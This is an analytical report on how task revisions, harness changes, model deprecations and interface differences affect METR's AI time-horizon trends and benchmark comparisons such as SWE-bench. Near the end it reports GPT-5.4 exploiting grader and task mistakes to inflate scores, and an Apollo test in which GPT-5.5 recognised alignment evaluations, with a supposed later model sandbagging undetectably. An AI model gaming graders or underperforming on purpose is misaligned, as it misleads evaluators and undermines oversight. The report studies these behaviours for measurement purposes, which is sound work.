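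METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and added 73, for a total of 228. The new tasks came from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and had passed its quality checks since the original study. METR also altered 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the definition of 27, the estimated human time for 13, and both for another 13. Many of the altered or removed tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or shortcuts that let a model earn credit too easily. Because scoring is part of the harness, some of the changes to the task set also changed the harness.

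The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made estimates for the strongest models more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the rest.

At the same time, METR moved from Vivaria, evaluation software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. It re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. It had tested two of the 14, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks with Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew those models. The revised trend therefore mixes results from Vivaria and Inspect.

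The table shows the doubling times that METR calculated before and after the revision, with 95% confidence intervals where it gave them.

| Models included | Old doubling time (days) | New doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

METR describes the fall in doubling time from 165 to 131 days as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is 21% shorter, but the rate of progress is the inverse of the doubling time, so progress is 26% faster (165.3 / 130.8 = 1.26). Over a year, time horizons grow by a factor of about 4.6 on the old trend and about 6.9 on the new one.

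The trend since 2019 hardly changed, partly because both versions begin with the same three points. METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their old results with the new ones. In a straight-line fit, the points furthest from the average date have the most influence on the slope, so sharing these early points makes the two slopes more similar. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of stability than it would be if METR had re-tested every model. METR also found that a straight line fitted the combined results slightly less well.

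The choice of starting year changes the doubling time more than the revision does. With the new measurements, the doubling time is 197 days for models released since 2019 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

### A new slope with almost no average change

METR published old and new estimates for seven of the re-tested models:

| Model | Old time horizon (minutes) | New time horizon (minutes) | Change |
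|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On a log scale, these changes average to a fall of only 4%. But the estimates for the two oldest models fell and those for the five newer ones rose, so the slope became steeper. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 54 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 before the revision and 91 times afterwards. Subtracting the average difference would have left almost all of this change.

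METR notes that the new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, is within the old confidence interval, though very close to its lower end of 129 days. It also warns that the interval is a poor guide here, because it allows for an entirely new set of tasks. METR kept 155 of the original 170 tasks and left 102 of those unaltered, so the two estimates should agree more closely than the interval suggests. Some of the difference may come from which models were used to fit the trends. The old trends used 17 models that were the best available when they came out, and the new trends used 11 such models.

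METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so produce a slightly different trend. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks. It considers the new set better overall and accepts the change in what the tasks measure.

A later statistical analysis may explain why the GPT-4 estimates moved so much. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take a person between about 2 and 30 minutes. Both GPT-4 estimates were in that range, where a small change in a model's success rate could correspond to a large change in its time horizon.

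The flat region may also have made the trend since 2023 steeper. Fithian concludes that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025.

### Separating the tasks from the software

METR ran five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect, and ran three of those models on the new tasks with both. The table gives the time horizons in minutes.

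| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | | |

METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to noise, and a relatively small share to the software. The data from the three models with four results each support this. When o3 and GPT-4o were both run in Vivaria, o3's time horizon was about 10 times GPT-4o's on the old tasks and 19 times on the new ones. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect on the old tasks raised the ratio only from 10 to 13. The new tasks widened the gap by about 0.9 doublings, and the new software by about 0.35.

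METR tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with Vivaria, so the software cannot have caused the 35% fall in the model's time horizon.

### Limits of agreement for Vivaria and Inspect

The method that HIV researchers use to compare two assays also works for these five pairs. The first step is to divide each model's Inspect horizon on the old tasks by its Vivaria horizon. This gives 0.65 for GPT-4o, 1.05 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.83 for o3, 1.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale of doublings (base-2 logarithms), the five ratios have a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.39, so:

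limits of agreement = −0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.39 = −0.86 to 0.67 doublings

Converted back into ratios, the mean is 0.94 and the limits are 0.55 and 1.59. Inspect gave time horizons about 6% shorter on average, but a single model's time horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 45% shorter to 59% longer.

In log10 units, the limits are −0.26 to 0.20, narrower than those for any of the HIV assay pairs described earlier. But AI forecasters often compare smaller differences than doctors do. For example, on the old tasks, GPT-5's time horizon was only 1.2 times that of Claude Opus 4.1, released the same week. With a doubling time of 131 days, the limits correspond to three to four months of progress in either direction.

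Five pairs are too few to give precise limits. The 95% confidence interval for the mean ratio runs from 0.67 to 1.31, so Inspect could shorten time horizons by a third on average, or lengthen them by almost as much. Allowing for the small sample, the range for a sixth model's ratio would be 0.41 to 2.12.

The limits also include noise between runs. Two sets of runs on Vivaria alone would have given somewhat different time horizons, and we cannot tell from the five pairs how much of the spread comes from the software. METR's published confidence intervals do not resolve this, because they cover variation in the selection of tasks as well as between runs, and so overstate the noise in a comparison that uses the same tasks twice.

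METR's statistical tests are more informative because they compare the two systems task by task. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. It reports no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though that model's time horizon rose by 34%. Across the five models, average scores were higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher with Inspect on 31. Only three tasks individually showed a significant difference, which could easily happen by chance with so many tests.

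On the new tasks, o3's time horizon was 3% longer with Inspect. Its 17% fall on the old tasks may therefore have been partly noise or have depended on tasks that METR later changed.

For forecasters, it matters more whether the change of software altered the slope. A straight line fitted to the five ratios against the models' release dates rises by 0.04 doublings per month, which means that newer models tended to do relatively better under Inspect. If every model since 2023 had followed that pattern, the change of software alone would have cut the doubling time from 165 days to about 136. But the 95% confidence interval for this effect corresponds to doubling times from 105 to 193 days, and GPT-4o accounts for about half of the fitted rise. Although the average offset was small, the comparison can't rule out a sizeable effect on the slope.

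### The March 2026 correction to the analysis

On 3 March 2026, METR removed an unintended penalty from its curve fitting. This lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, even though METR had not run the models again.

Until then, METR had chosen each model's time horizon h and steepness β to fit its passes and fails as closely as possible while also keeping β small:

quantity to maximise = C × (log-likelihood of the results) − β²

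The constant C was 10, which was small enough for the penalty to matter. Since a smaller β gives a smaller penalty, every curve was slightly too shallow. A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, and there are few very long tasks to show where its success rate drops. A shallower curve that still fits the short tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the model's estimated time horizon is too long. METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

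The mistake made the trend too steep. Suppose the correction had no effect on the March 2023 GPT-4, lowered the time horizons of February 2026 models by 20%, and grew steadily in between. A doubling time of 131 days would then become about 136 days.

Because of the same sensitivity to short tasks, a harness fault that makes a strong model fail a few trivial tasks could lengthen its measured time horizon. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. When METR recalculated it as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the time horizon fell to 9 hours, because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to account for a few failures on easy tasks.

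METR tried several other reasonable changes to the analysis. The table shows how they affected the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon at the time.

| Analysis | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard analysis after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Both changes together | 5 h 20 min |

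About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changed most models' time horizons by only 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell much more, almost entirely because of five machine learning research tasks that METR had taken from a benchmark called RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these tasks, which Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate. Near the top of the task set's range, a handful of tasks can add several hours to an estimate.

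The adjustment for human task times deals with errors in those times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many overestimates, much as blood samples chosen for their high viral loads tend to give lower results when retested. To estimate the effect, METR added more error to the task times, measured how the time horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to no error. This method is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a reduction in the time horizon of anywhere from 0% to 60% for the strongest models.

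METR found that errors in task times had little effect on the 50% time horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. If only the newest models' horizons are overestimated, the trend across models will look too steep.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the slope of the trend was much more stable than the time horizons themselves. Counting people's failed attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people fail are harder than they appear from the times of successful attempts alone. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

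The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for harder tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the newest models' time horizons would be too short as well. The true doubling time would then be shorter than METR's estimate.

### The November 2026 estimate

The enlarged task set soon became too easy. A February progress report (METR, 2026) described it as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already passed most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The lower end is the same as the January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months before Opus 4.6.

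That does not mean the two models might be equally capable, because the interval allows for a different set of tasks, and the newer model did better on the tasks METR used. But Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally and thinks models at this level are very hard to tell apart.

METR's November update added tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months across the old and new task sets (95% confidence interval: 2.1 to 4.9 months). The longest time horizon measured for a public model was 27 hours, on the new tasks with checkable answers.

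The new estimate of 3.6 months is about 110 days, compared with 131 days in January. This is not good evidence that progress has accelerated since January, because 131 days (4.3 months) is well inside the new interval. The long-run figure of 196 days (6.4 months) is outside it, which suggests that recent progress has been faster than the average since 2019, as METR's January figures already suggested.

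The new estimate also depends on how well time horizons on the old and new tasks correspond. In January, METR kept about nine tenths of its original tasks, but its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 still changed by 21%. Much longer and more open-ended tasks could change the doubling time further, in either direction.

These figures are easy to confuse. METR's original plot showed a doubling time of about seven months for models since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the original figure as four months, which is close to the January 2026 estimate for models since 2023.

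The November tasks also included some that a program cannot easily score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The choice of tasks therefore affects what a trend measures as well as how steep it is. A trend based on tasks with checkable answers does not show how quickly models are improving at this kind of judgement.

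### Epoch AI's re-run of SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI had already concluded that the scaffold affects a model's score on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model's own abilities do. On 12 February 2026, it introduced version 2.0.0 of its setup for the benchmark. According to the changelog on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, this was a major upgrade to the scaffold, the environments in which models work and their token limits. Epoch AI re-tested what it called key models and reported that they performed significantly better.

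The three parts changed together, so the improvement does not show which one had been limiting the models. A larger token limit could help a model that used to run out of tokens before finishing, and a repaired environment could help one whose correct code had failed to run. A larger token limit could also steepen the trend, as it did in AISI's tests.

The parts of a harness depend closely on one another, as Epoch AI's prompt shows. The prompt specifies the software fault to fix, the available tools and the token limit. It also includes an instruction not to modify the tests. The grader uses the project's original tests, so a model that renames a function and updates the tests to match can fail even if its solution works.

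By default, Epoch AI's graph now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards. This resembles re-baselining a patient after a change of assay, and it prevents the upgrade from looking like a sudden advance in AI. If Epoch AI had kept the old scores for older models, and the upgrade had added 8 points to every score from the midpoint of the series onwards, the fitted line would have risen by an extra 12 points. However, models that Epoch AI did not re-test disappear from the default graph, which leaves fewer points for estimating a trend. METR instead stitched old results for the earliest models to its new results, which kept the longer history but mixed two setups.

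Restricting the graph to one version does not make its scores comparable with those developers publish. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% with Epoch AI's scaffold, whereas OpenAI had reported 76.3%. GPT-5.2 scored 74% in Epoch AI's tests, an improvement of 6 points, but a chart that combined OpenAI's score for the older model with Epoch AI's score for the newer one would show a decline of about 2 points.

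## Changes in the models that rule out a fixed harness

METR and Epoch AI chose to upgrade their test setups, but evaluators often have no choice. Developers withdraw old models, and new ones may not run in an old harness.

### Developers withdraw old models

All seven models in METR's table of old and new time horizons are closed. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, private and lets customers send requests to its servers. Once the developer stops accepting requests, outside evaluators usually cannot test the model again. METR ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks just before OpenAI withdrew the models, but only with its old software, so it can't measure how the new software would have changed their scores.

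Normal access is also ending for most of the five models that METR ran on the old tasks with both systems. The table shows the dates, according to OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Model | End of normal access |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 |
| o3 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o | 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No date announced |

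If METR changed its software again in late January 2027, it could run only Claude Opus 4.5 in both the old and new systems without special arrangements. Such arrangements are sometimes possible, since OpenAI may sell a developer dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and Amazon Bedrock and some other services set their own shutdown dates for Anthropic's models.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires most models, though it may give as little as two weeks for preview models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, so 60 days is enough for a last round of tests. But those tests can link the old harness to a new one only if the new harness already exists.

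Anthropic withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 a year after release and Opus 4 after 13 months, and it scheduled Sonnet 4.5 to retire 14 months after release. At METR's January estimate of a 131-day doubling time, 14 months is a little over three doublings. An evaluator who adopts a new harness can therefore retest only the models from a short part of Anthropic's trend.

Frozen plasma avoids this problem, as Amendola and colleagues showed when they retested a sample from 2015 with a newer assay. Open-weight models are similar because anyone can download and keep the weights. Evaluators can also copy weights as often as they like, whereas each test uses up some of a plasma sample. Anthropic preserves the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again. For now, only Anthropic has access to them, and the company acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need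 for comparative studies.

Keeping a model's weights does not guarantee a repeatable score. Epoch AI lists parts of the serving setup that can also affect results, including the hardware, the program that runs the model and the template that formats its conversations. Even dividing a model differently among several chips has a small but measurable effect. An evaluator who wants to repeat a test years later should therefore save the serving software with the weights. Tasks that use live websites may still change, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives the example of sites adding CAPTCHAs, puzzles that block automated visitors.

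### Old and new models need different interfaces

Although GPT-2's weights have been public since 2019, METR did not test it again, partly because the tool-calling scaffold would have needed significant changes to work with GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Tool calling requires a model to give its commands in a set format, but GPT-2 was trained only to continue text. A scaffold that turned GPT-2's text into usable commands would do work that newer models do themselves.

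The opposite problem is that newer models no longer accept some settings that older harnesses use. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, harnesses must remove the temperature setting when a GPT-6 model is reasoning, and evaluators cannot turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API, the interface programs use to send requests to its models.

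A service can also ignore a setting without returning an error to alert the evaluator. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, ignores temperature settings for Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. The harness runs normally, but the evaluator no longer controls the temperature. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, changing the temperature from 1.0 to 0 lowered one coding model's score by 11 points.

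Some harnesses also prefill the answer, writing its first few words and letting the model continue. This can force the answer into a format the grader recognises. The *Model Migration Guide* notes that prefilled answers cause an error on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and usually recommends a separate setting for the output format instead. That setting may have the same effect, but using it still changes the harness.

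Reasoning settings are particularly hard to hold constant. For CORE-Bench, the HAL team gave reasoning models from developers other than OpenAI a budget of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens for low, medium or high reasoning, according to *CORE-Bench Hard*. Claude Opus 5.5 rejects fixed reasoning budgets and accepts only effort levels, which guide how much it reasons, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. At the same effort level, Opus 5.5 tends to reason more per step than Opus 5. Its default level is also medium, while Opus 5's is high, so a harness that doesn't set the level will test the two models at different levels.

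Even a fixed number of tokens can cover different amounts of text in different models. A developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that the newer model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. At that ratio, AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens would cover as much text as about 1.85 million tokens did with the older model.

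Evaluators could once reach most models through a single interface, OpenAI's Chat Completions, because other companies offered compatible versions. GPT-6 Astra still accepts Chat Completions requests, but it can call tools only through OpenAI's newer Responses interface. An agent harness built on Chat Completions therefore needs changes before it can test OpenAI's newer models.

### Some models need their earlier reasoning

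Many recent models reason in writing before each action. When the harness requests the next step, it can send that reasoning back to the model or leave it out. MiniMax (2025) found that many users of its M2 model were leaving it out, and attributed this to the Chat Completions API, which does not support sending reasoning back.

On τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, M2 scored 87 when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and 64 when it did not. Epoch AI cites this 23-point difference as the benefit of using MiniMax's interface. The difference was 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a test of web research, 7.8 on GAIA, and 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. The 2.2-point difference is small enough to be noise if each score came from a single run. MiniMax published these figures to encourage people to use its model correctly, and they may not apply to other models.

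OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports a smaller gain. In internal tests, moving from Chat Completions to Responses improved SWE-bench results by 3% with the same prompt and setup. Responses can carry reasoning from one step to the next, but the two interfaces also differ in other ways.

These differences can bias a trend line. A harness that discards earlier reasoning may lower the scores of reasoning models, but it does not affect older models that do not reason in writing. If an evaluator uses such a harness for a whole series, progress may look slower than it was.

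But an evaluator cannot fix this by always keeping the reasoning. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all of an agent's earlier reasoning raised its average score on 80 tasks from 62.67 to 71.78 and cut the tokens it had to read by 63%. The effects were hard to predict because a small deletion could lead the agent to choose a different tool and then different later steps. Randomly deleting 10% of the reasoning tokens cut the total input by 60.5%, but deleting 20% cut it by only 44.0%.

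Anthropic now restricts how a harness can edit the record of earlier steps. With Claude Opus 5.5, the API checks whether anything before a block of reasoning has changed since the model produced that block. If so, it rejects the request by default for accounts created since 31 August 2026. The harness can instead have the API drop the affected reasoning, but the model must then continue without it.

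This rule affects harnesses that shorten old tool results to save space, as Lewis's modified harness did. With Opus 5.5, an evaluator using such a harness would have to give up some of the model's reasoning or switch to Anthropic's own compaction method. Either choice would make the harness different from the one used to test earlier models.

### Models may suit their developer's scaffold

The HAL team designed its leaderboard assuming that a single scaffold could work with many models, but its CORE-Bench results made the team doubt this. The table compares CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold the team used for all developers' models, with Anthropic's Claude Code, using the original grading.

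| Model | Release | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42% | 78% |

Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the score fell by 9 percentage points with CORE-Agent and rose by 36 with Claude Code. A forecaster who kept either scaffold throughout would have had a consistent series, but the two series would have led to opposite conclusions about progress.

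Each score comes from one run on 45 tasks. Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, which could easily be chance. Opus 4.5 solved 16 more with Claude Code, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Higher spending does not explain it either, since the Claude Code run cost $87 and the CORE-Agent run $169. However, the reasoning settings may have differed. Both Sonnet models' CORE-Agent scores come from runs with high reasoning.

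The HAL team does not know why Opus 4.5 did so much better with Claude Code. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with it, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Sonnet 4 also did better with Claude Code, so tuning of the 4.5 models probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In either case, CORE-Agent would suit the newest models less well, and a trend measured with it would understate the improvement across generations.

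Repeated runs could show how much of the pattern is noise, but Anthropic has retired Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 and plans to retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has also paused adding new models.

A model trained with one harness can still perform well in others. *MiniMax M2.5*, a description of the model by FriendliAI, which hosts it, gives SWE-bench Verified scores for two harnesses that MiniMax calls "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike those used in the model's training. M2.5 scored 79.7 with Droid and 76.1 with OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same, with 78.9 and 75.9.

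A developer's own scaffold also changes. Snorkel AI, a data company, publishes a leaderboard that measures how code quality declines as AI agents keep modifying a program. Its entry for GPT-5.6 Sol used version 0.145.0 of OpenAI's Codex, while two entries for GPT-6 Astra used versions 0.153.3 and 0.159.2. A trend line labelled "Codex" could therefore combine several harnesses.

### Models outgrow the tasks

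A harness can also become useless because its tasks are too easy. In May 2026, METR added an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and gave notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had enlarged its task set only a few months earlier.

METR's formula can estimate a model's time horizon, h, only if the model fails some tasks. If it passes every attempt, raising h always makes those passes more probable, so the fit keeps improving and there is no finite estimate. If it fails only a few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on those tasks.

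An assay has an upper limit too, but a laboratory can measure a sample that exceeds it by diluting the sample tenfold, testing it again and multiplying the result by ten. Evaluators have no equivalent method. AISI's token limit lowers the newest models' success rates to a measurable level, but no known factor converts the result into the time horizon those models would have without the limit.

Evaluators therefore need harder tasks, which often come with their own environments and graders. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside plots that show how closely a task's difficulty for AI tracks the time a person needs to complete it, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks.

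The grader may need to change before models reach the top of the range. On CORE-Bench, automatic grading worked well until agents solved about 80% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 often used a correct method that the benchmark's designers had not expected, and the grader marked its answers wrong. The leaderboard gives a hand-checked score (95%) only for this run, so comparing it with older models' automatic scores would be misleading.

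### Models can react to the test

Developers can train a model to do well in a particular harness, and the model itself may act differently if it recognises a test. The comparison with viral load testing fails here, because a blood sample does not respond to being tested. A patient might take their pills more carefully before an appointment, but this would lower the true viral load, and the assay would correctly measure the lower value. Some assays underestimate certain HIV subtypes, but those subtypes did not evolve in response to the assays.

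Some changes in behaviour are unrelated to recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier OpenAI models to ask the user for clarification instead of making an assumption. In an office this could prevent mistakes, but most harnesses have no user to reply, so the agent may stop before finishing and the grader would record a failure. OpenAI suggests instructions that make the model continue, but adding them for Astra alone would give it a different prompt from its predecessors.

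Safeguards can lower a score in a similar way. Claude Opus 5.5 has a biology classifier as well as a cybersecurity one. These programs screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier blocks a request, the API returns an ordinary response with a label marking it as a refusal. A harness that does not check the label could count the refusal as a wrong answer. The API can also retry the request on another Claude model, and the final score would then combine the abilities of two models. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report how many results were affected by refusals.

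Because of changes like these, a harness offset measured on older models may not apply to newer ones. Two harnesses might give the same scores for a model that never refuses, but different scores for a successor that sometimes does, if only one of them handles refusals correctly.

Models can also raise their scores by exploiting mistakes in the grader or the task. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the first results implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes came from such exploits, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting them. The difference is 1.1 doublings, or almost five months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. If newer models exploit mistakes more often and reviewers miss it, the trend will look too steep.

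Reviewers may also have less to examine because, by default, Claude Opus 5.5 returns blank text for both its reasoning and the short notes it writes between tool calls. An older harness would miss this text even if it saves everything it receives, unless an evaluator changed its settings. Anthropic's safeguards might also block a request that pushes the model to repeat its internal reasoning in its answer.

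OpenAI describes a test in which the evaluation group Apollo looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that a high score might block its release or lead to training that removed some of its knowledge. The model still answered almost every question correctly, a result with little sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), against 0% in comparison samples. Recognising the test did not noticeably lower GPT-5.5's score, but a later model could respond by underperforming on purpose, and evaluators could not detect this from its score alone.

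## Whether to use the same harness or the best harness for each model

An evaluator can test every model in the same harness, test each model in the best harness they can find for it, or test each model in the product its developer supplies. These designs estimate different quantities, so they can give different rates of progress for the same models.

### What each design estimates

Let S(m, h) be the average score of model m over many runs in harness h.

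| Design | Quantity it estimates |
|---|---|
| Fixed harness | S(m, h₀), with the same harness h₀ for every model |
| Tailored harness | the highest S(m, h) that any harness could produce |
| Product comparison | S(m, hₘ), where hₘ is the scaffold its developer supplies for m |

Using the same harness for every model measures performance under one set of conditions, while tailoring the harness to each model estimates the most that model can do. Trying to find that maximum is called elicitation. Nobody can try every possible harness, so a tailored score is only a lower bound on the model's maximum performance. A product comparison measures the model and harness together without separating their contributions.

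In the Terminal-Bench 4 tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5 when both models used the PI harness and lost when both used OpenHands. With the best harness tested for each model, GPT solved 38 of the 63 tasks and Claude solved 36. In their developers' own products, GPT solved 35 with Codex and Claude solved 31 with Claude Code.

A developer's product is therefore not always the best harness for its model. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on the study's other two task sets, but Codex did not give GPT its highest score on any of the three.

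### The case for a fixed harness

The argument for a fixed harness has four steps:

1. A forecaster wants to know how much better one model is than another.
2. A difference between their scores can come from the models, the harnesses or chance.
3. If both models run in the same harness, there is no difference between harnesses.
4. Any difference in score beyond chance therefore comes from the models.

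A fixed harness also limits what Epoch AI's newsletter calls hill-climbing, in which an evaluator keeps adjusting the harness to raise a model's score on one particular test.

A fixed harness can detect large improvements between generations. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% for Claude Opus 4 with the SWE-agent harness. With mini-SWE-agent, they rose from 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude and Gemini models of the same generation, developers' published scores were only 2 to 4 points above the best open-source results. On this benchmark, a fixed harness seems to miss little compared with the 24-point gains.

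### When identical software treats models unequally

The weak point is the fourth step. Under the equation used earlier for the parts of a score, subtracting one model's score from another's in the same harness gives:

difference in scores = difference in capability + difference in fit + difference in noise

Running every model in the same harness cancels any effect the harness has on all of them equally, but the harness may still suit some models better than others. PI, for example, sets no default time limit on the commands an agent runs. If a command never finishes, the agent waits indefinitely and receives no error message. Li and colleagues found 34 runs that ended this way. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limit on most commands, so PI suits it better than a model that doesn't. Similarly, version 1.0 of Roche's Amplicor Monitor underestimated viral load in patients with some HIV subtypes,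 even when laboratories tested every patient in the same way.

One argument for a fixed harness is that setting a time limit is part of being a capable agent. This is reasonable if the model will have to work in software like PI. But if the products people use all supply a default limit, the test penalises a mistake that would rarely matter in practice.

Training can also change how well a model fits a harness. Li and colleagues cite Polar, a method that trains models through existing harnesses. The same model gained 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, its developer's harness. An evaluator who used one fixed harness could therefore have recorded a large improvement or almost none, depending on which of the two they chose.

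### The case for tailoring

If a harness prevents a model from doing something it could otherwise do, the score understates the model's capability. OpenAI calls this "a measurement failure" when the evaluator could have avoided it. The error can be large. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with more.

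However, evaluators may put more effort into some models than others. According to Starace, tuning scaffolds for two of the models in the original time horizon study took two to three engineer-weeks, and less time went into the rest. METR (2026) says in a note on Claude Code and Codex that it first developed Triframe, one of its two main scaffolds, for o1-preview and considers it best suited to reasoning models. Older, non-reasoning models may have had less suitable scaffolds.

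Suppose light tuning leaves the oldest model in a 24-month series with a time horizon 30% below its maximum, while the newest model reaches its own maximum. If the shortfall shrinks steadily (on a log scale) in between, a true doubling time of 6 months will appear as 5.3 months. The bias could also go the other way, because people have had longer to learn how to get good results from older models.

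Choosing the best of several scores adds another bias, because the highest score is partly luck. If several harnesses suit a model equally well, the higher of two scores will on average be 0.56 standard deviations of repeated runs too high, and the highest of five will be 1.16 too high. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the excess with five harnesses is about 1.7 points. An evaluator who tried one harness on each old model and five on each new one would count this excess as progress.

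An evaluator can avoid the second bias by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

### What evaluators do and recommend

METR follows this approach by choosing a scaffold on development tasks that are separate from its larger test set. METR says the options include ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex. At this stage it also fixes faults that cause spurious failures, and then it runs each test task six times. The method is a compromise between a fixed and a tailored harness, since models can have different scaffolds but most scaffolds come from a short list.

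In its February 2026 note, METR tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex, then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the test could have missed a moderate one.

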